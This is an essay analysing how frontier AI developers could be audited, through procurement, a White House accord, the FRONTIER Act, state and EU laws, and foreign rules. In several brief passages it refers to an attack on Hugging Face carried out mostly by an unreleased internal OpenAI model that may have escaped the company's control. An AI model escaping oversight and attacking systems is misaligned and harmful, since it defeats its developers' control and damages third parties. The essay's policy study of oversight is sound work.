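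Losing federal sales would cost a leading developer little at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. A month earlier the Defense Department had given four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is at most 4% of annual revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue. But companies sell a product for $1 only when they badly want the customer, so the government may have more influence than its spending alone would give it. The government could also choose the auditor and pay for the audit, which would cost little compared with the discount and give the developer less control over the result.

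### Weak audits and unsold models

Market pressure can also produce bad audits. If a purchasing manager asks only whether a supplier has had an independent audit, a developer can answer yes after a limited audit that costs $300,000. A moderate-assurance audit that costs $1 million would let it give the same answer and might uncover something embarrassing. Developers would soon learn to buy the cheaper audit, much as clients once looked for the cyber insurer that asked the fewest questions.

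A buyer can avoid some of this by specifying the assurance level, the subjects the audit must cover and the auditor's qualifications, and by asking for the auditor's list of what it could not examine. Few hospitals or law firms have anyone who can write such a specification, but a large insurer or a defense agency could hire a specialist, and smaller buyers could copy the result. Even a public buyer's specification might cover only the product it was paying for and miss an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

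An insurer that covers the whole company has more reason to ask about internal models, because it may have to pay for the harm they do. So do shareholders, who own the whole company. For a developer that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, investors may be the only people with much leverage, and they have probably already decided to trust its founders for years without seeing a product.

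## Voluntary commitments and legal duties to be audited

If customers and investors don't insist on an audit, a developer can still promise to have one, or a law can require it. On September 29, 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made such a promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump.

### The White House Accord

The one-page accord describes four layers of control, according to National Law Review. First, each company monitors whether its models behave as intended and what they can do, including whether they could hack into systems or help with biological or chemical attacks. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator tests the same things. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives both sets of reports and makes sure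 the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could be valuable, because the managers who receive a bad report often also have to meet the release date. But the accord doesn't put the committee in charge of choosing or paying the auditor. In a US public company, by contrast, the directors' audit committee hires, pays and oversees the financial auditor.

The accord has no penalties, names no auditors and sets no technical standards. Under it, companies don't have to publish the audit results, and no federal agency supervises them. Trump called it "morally binding". A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor to run a narrow test and write a report that only the directors see. The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely advertised an audit would take a legal risk, but one that never mentioned the audit again would be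 much harder to catch.

Two signatories have since published terms for outside evaluators, Anthropic in October and OpenAI in November. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the accord's third layer, while none of OpenAI's four evaluators checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The accord has no deadline, so a signatory that has announced nothing is not late. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Shared standards could matter more than another evaluator's contract, because auditors could then test all six companies against the same requirements.

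Companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and finished its framework in August. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was about half the available points, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some companies may have done work they didn't disclose, but outsiders can't rely on that.

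### Three tiers of duty in the FRONTIER Act

The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. The FRONTIER Act would do this for outside audits, with duties that grow with a developer's size. The table shows the tiers in the version of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties | Outside audit |
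|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework; register; report on the risks of internal models, normally every three months | Yearly compliance audit |
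| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Give an IVO access to records, staff and systems, and respond to its findings | Continuing IVO assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The assessments would cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The incident rule might also have helped in that case. If OpenAI's models had already escaped its control when they reached the open internet in May, the company would have had to tell the government within 72 hours of learning enough to believe they had escaped, weeks before the attack.

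This legal duty often wouldn't cover developers that have no customers to satisfy, although a law could. A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so one that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would need no audit. If it never released a model, it wouldn't have to publish a model report either. Safe Superintelligence could be in this position. Congress could close the gap by applying the duty to any company with very high spending, whatever its revenue.

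The thresholds could also become outdated, because the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The model would be just as dangerous, but its developer would have no duties under the bill.

The compliance audit has stricter terms than the accord's third layer. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The bill is unclear about which version the government receives. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy, even on request, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they have redacted.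 Congress should choose the second, since an official who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether the redactions hide a trade secret or a broken promise.

### What follows a bad finding

If an IVO finds that a very large developer's biological safeguards are too weak and recommends a better filter, it has to send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't delay the bad news.

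By March 15 the developer must describe in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendation. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31 the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish its own summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

The bill doesn't require the developer to publish its response or the IVO's opinion of it. The public might therefore learn that the safeguards were weak in early March but not whether anyone had fixed them. The developer may also redact whatever it reasonably needs to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover most of what an IVO would write about a filter. The developer must describe and justify each redaction. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general objects, the Under Secretary has 30 days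 to decide whether the redaction is proper.

The developer also doesn't clearly have to install the filter. It faces fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a response or publication deadline, or misleading the Under Secretary about the assessment, but this list doesn't include leaving a weakness in place. The Under Secretary might be able to require repairs through the minimum standards for frameworks, since a large developer that breaks its framework can also be fined. Otherwise the developer could reply that it plans no changes, receive a critical opinion and carry on. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. An order to repair a specific weakness by a fixed date, with a right of appeal, would fill most of this gap in the bill.

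The fines are modest for the companies that would face them. A developer that expected to earn $10 million a day from a new model could easily afford a fine of $1 million a day for denying an IVO access to it. The power to seek a court injunction is therefore more important than the fine. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue, which offers some protection if the federal government chooses not to act. If the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would pause, but it could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision.

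### Emergency orders

An IVO that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 5, the developer would have until March 15 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse by April 19 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Courts could review a final order, but until one was issued they could hear only constitutional claims against the provisional order. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten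 years.

How often the Secretary could use this power would depend on the bill's odd definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, and such a chance can be present for years before anything happens. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary act against almost any model that carried a serious risk. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, and the developer and the IVO would both have to guess which risks qualified.

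The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral. If the Secretary ignored one, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict the model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, because the bill makes these orders the only means of doing so. The Secretary must tell Congress about every order within three days but doesn't have to report a referral that led to no action. Requiring such reports would be an easy way to discourage the Secretary from ignoring an IVO for political reasons.

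*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the July bill for offering whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but an engineer who knows that managers misled the IVO may have no incident to report.

### Where the bill stands

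In September Saxena reported that the House might combine the bill with 11 related ones for a floor vote in December. Instead, its sponsors are rewriting it. Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic cosponsor, released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised that the full text would follow. The text still wasn't public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

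A bill that hasn't passed when a Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all members vote, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. They would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

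*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports similar doubts from three speakers at a Washington conference on December 1. A Utah legislator and a privacy advocate did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year. The head of a technology trade group expected some federal action but questioned how much it would cover.

### Duties in the states and Europe

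Until Congress acts, a developer's legal duty to be audited depends on where it does business. In *United States*, Tam describes frontier safety laws in four states, and only the Illinois law requires yearly outside audits. Connecticut's law, which the table leaves out, is narrower and covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

| Law | Is an outside audit required? | What it covers | Starting date |
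|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Developers publish a safety framework and report incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Compliance with the developer's own framework | January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | No, but a voluntary code calls for outside evaluations | Tests of the riskiest models | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

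California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Without an audit, though, officials may not find out that a developer has broken its framework unless an employee tells them or something goes wrong.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can run the evaluations themselves. The European Commission can also choose to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, which would make the Commission something close to a public auditor.

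The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a recognized way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception is fair while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a shortage of auditors weaken the rule. Signatories also review each year whether they have followed their own frameworks, but they can do this without an outsider.

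OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign the code. Meta must still comply with the act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

Europe therefore has a weaker audit duty than Illinois but much larger fines. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. The risk of such a fine gives a developer a good reason to have an outsider look for violations before the Commission does, even if the law doesn't require it.

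### What federal preemption would displace

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but the July clause has no end date.

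The bill's timing could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. If the bill became law in March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rule that month, while the federal one would not apply until March 2028. Illinois could also lose its first audits, due in January 2028. The state could argue that its law isn't "new" because it came first, but the sponsors' summary would weaken that argument. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one began.

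Trahan's November summary instead proposes floor preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that under this approach the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. California's November plan for mandatory assessments by licensed IVOs would then be much more likely to survive preemption.

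Courts would still have to decide what "more protective" means. SB 315 applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, regardless of how much they spend on AI. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. One with $20 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion over the same period would need an audit only under the federal bill. If judges compared the laws as a whole, Illinois might lose its audit requirement. Comparing them duty by duty and company by company would be better.

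The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants a single national rulebook for AI. Its chief economist estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, so it is very weak evidence of what audits would cost a handful of developers, who could often use one report to satisfy several states.

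A better argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe would spread beyond the state that failed to prevent it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, accepts this and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But his own frontier safety bill died in the Utah Senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). States would have more reason to defer to the federal government if it had already passed something to replace their laws.

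### Does a mandate lead to minimal compliance?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology raises a plausible concern about minimal compliance. A reluctant developer could answer every question narrowly, offer its least informative staff for interviews and treat the report as a formality. An auditor can find much more when the company wants to know the answer.

But minimal compliance seems to depend at least as much on how an audit is designed as on whether the law requires it. Gujarat's pollution audits were compulsory both before and after the auditors' incentives changed, yet false passes became far rarer after the change.

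Voluntary audits also tend to miss the companies that need them most. Suppose three careful developers have one serious flaw each, three reluctant ones have three each, and only the careful ones volunteer. If voluntary audits catch 60% of flaws, they will find 1.8 on average. Mandatory audits would cover all 12 flaws, so they would find more if they caught more than 15%. This comparison leaves out the risk that a reluctant developer could use a shallow audit to reassure the public. Publishing the scope and limits of each audit would reduce that risk, though many readers will only notice that the company passed.

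Matthew Schruers, the trade group's president, told the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested using bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The need for a definition is a good reason to start with compliance audits, which measure a company against its own written promises. It is a weaker argument for waiting to require audits, because companies and auditors have little incentive to agree on standards for audits that nobody has to undergo.

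Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. The audit duties in the FRONTIER Act and SB 315 would apply to almost none of them. Even the lowest federal tier applies only to developers with a very expensive model. A single AI chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour.

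The wording could still cover some small companies by accident. The bill counts both the original training run and any later modification toward the 10²⁶ operations. A startup that spent $50,000 adapting someone else's open model might therefore count as a frontier developer and have to publish reports and disclose incidents. It wouldn't need an audit, but Congress should make clear that only a company's own computing counts.

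OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had not backed a federal mandate of this kind before. Its support makes commercial sense because it already pays for outside evaluations, and a mandate would make its rivals pay for them too. Supporting the mandate would also give OpenAI a say in the details, which matter more than the general principle. The bill would give IVOs timely access to any staff and unredacted records they reasonably need, while OpenAI's current terms let Apollo Research interview only approved employees. OpenAI's position on this access clause would be a better measure of its support than its position on audits in general.

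### Developers outside the United States and Europe

Few other countries have binding rules for frontier models, and those rules are mild. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce their risks and report the results to the government. It doesn't require an outside audit of those models, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines.

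China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. A company can do the assessment itself or hire an outsider. The government's technical requirements focus on illegal or politically unacceptable content, so a model could pass without anyone having tested whether it would escape control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, also made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. These include testing models before release, but they don't give outside auditors any right of access.

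As written, the FRONTIER Act could apply to Chinese developers, because it covers any organization operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". Many would probably fall below its thresholds. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a thirtieth of the American threshold and less than a third of the European one. Newer Chinese models have probably used more, and a company as rich as Alibaba could reach the top tier. But such a company might refuse to let an IVO licensed by the US government read its records, or the Chinese government might forbid it to. American officials could then try to stop the company from selling its service in the United States, but they could do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

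Financial auditing offers some encouragement, because it shows that access to a valuable market can overcome a government's objections. For years China kept PCAOB inspectors away from the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges if the inspectors were locked out for three years in a row. In August 2022 China agreed to let them in. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits covered by their first two reports, published in 2023. However, a developer that gives its models away has less to lose than a company that needs American investors.

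The joint statement that nearly 30 countries supported in 2026 creates no right of access and no fines. Its supporters could achieve more by agreeing to accept each other's audits. Six developers would then need a total of six audits a year, rather than the 180 required if 30 countries each demanded their own, and a developer that refused to be audited would risk losing 30 markets at once. The countries would first need common rules on auditors' competence and independence, because each government would have to trust auditors it had not approved.

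China is unlikely to join such an arrangement soon, but technical cooperation could start without one. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena of plans for a bill that would let American AI laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures, testing protocols and verification methods. With a shared test, each country could examine its own developers and report results that the other understood. Each would still have to trust the other's results until they developed a way to check them without exposing the models.
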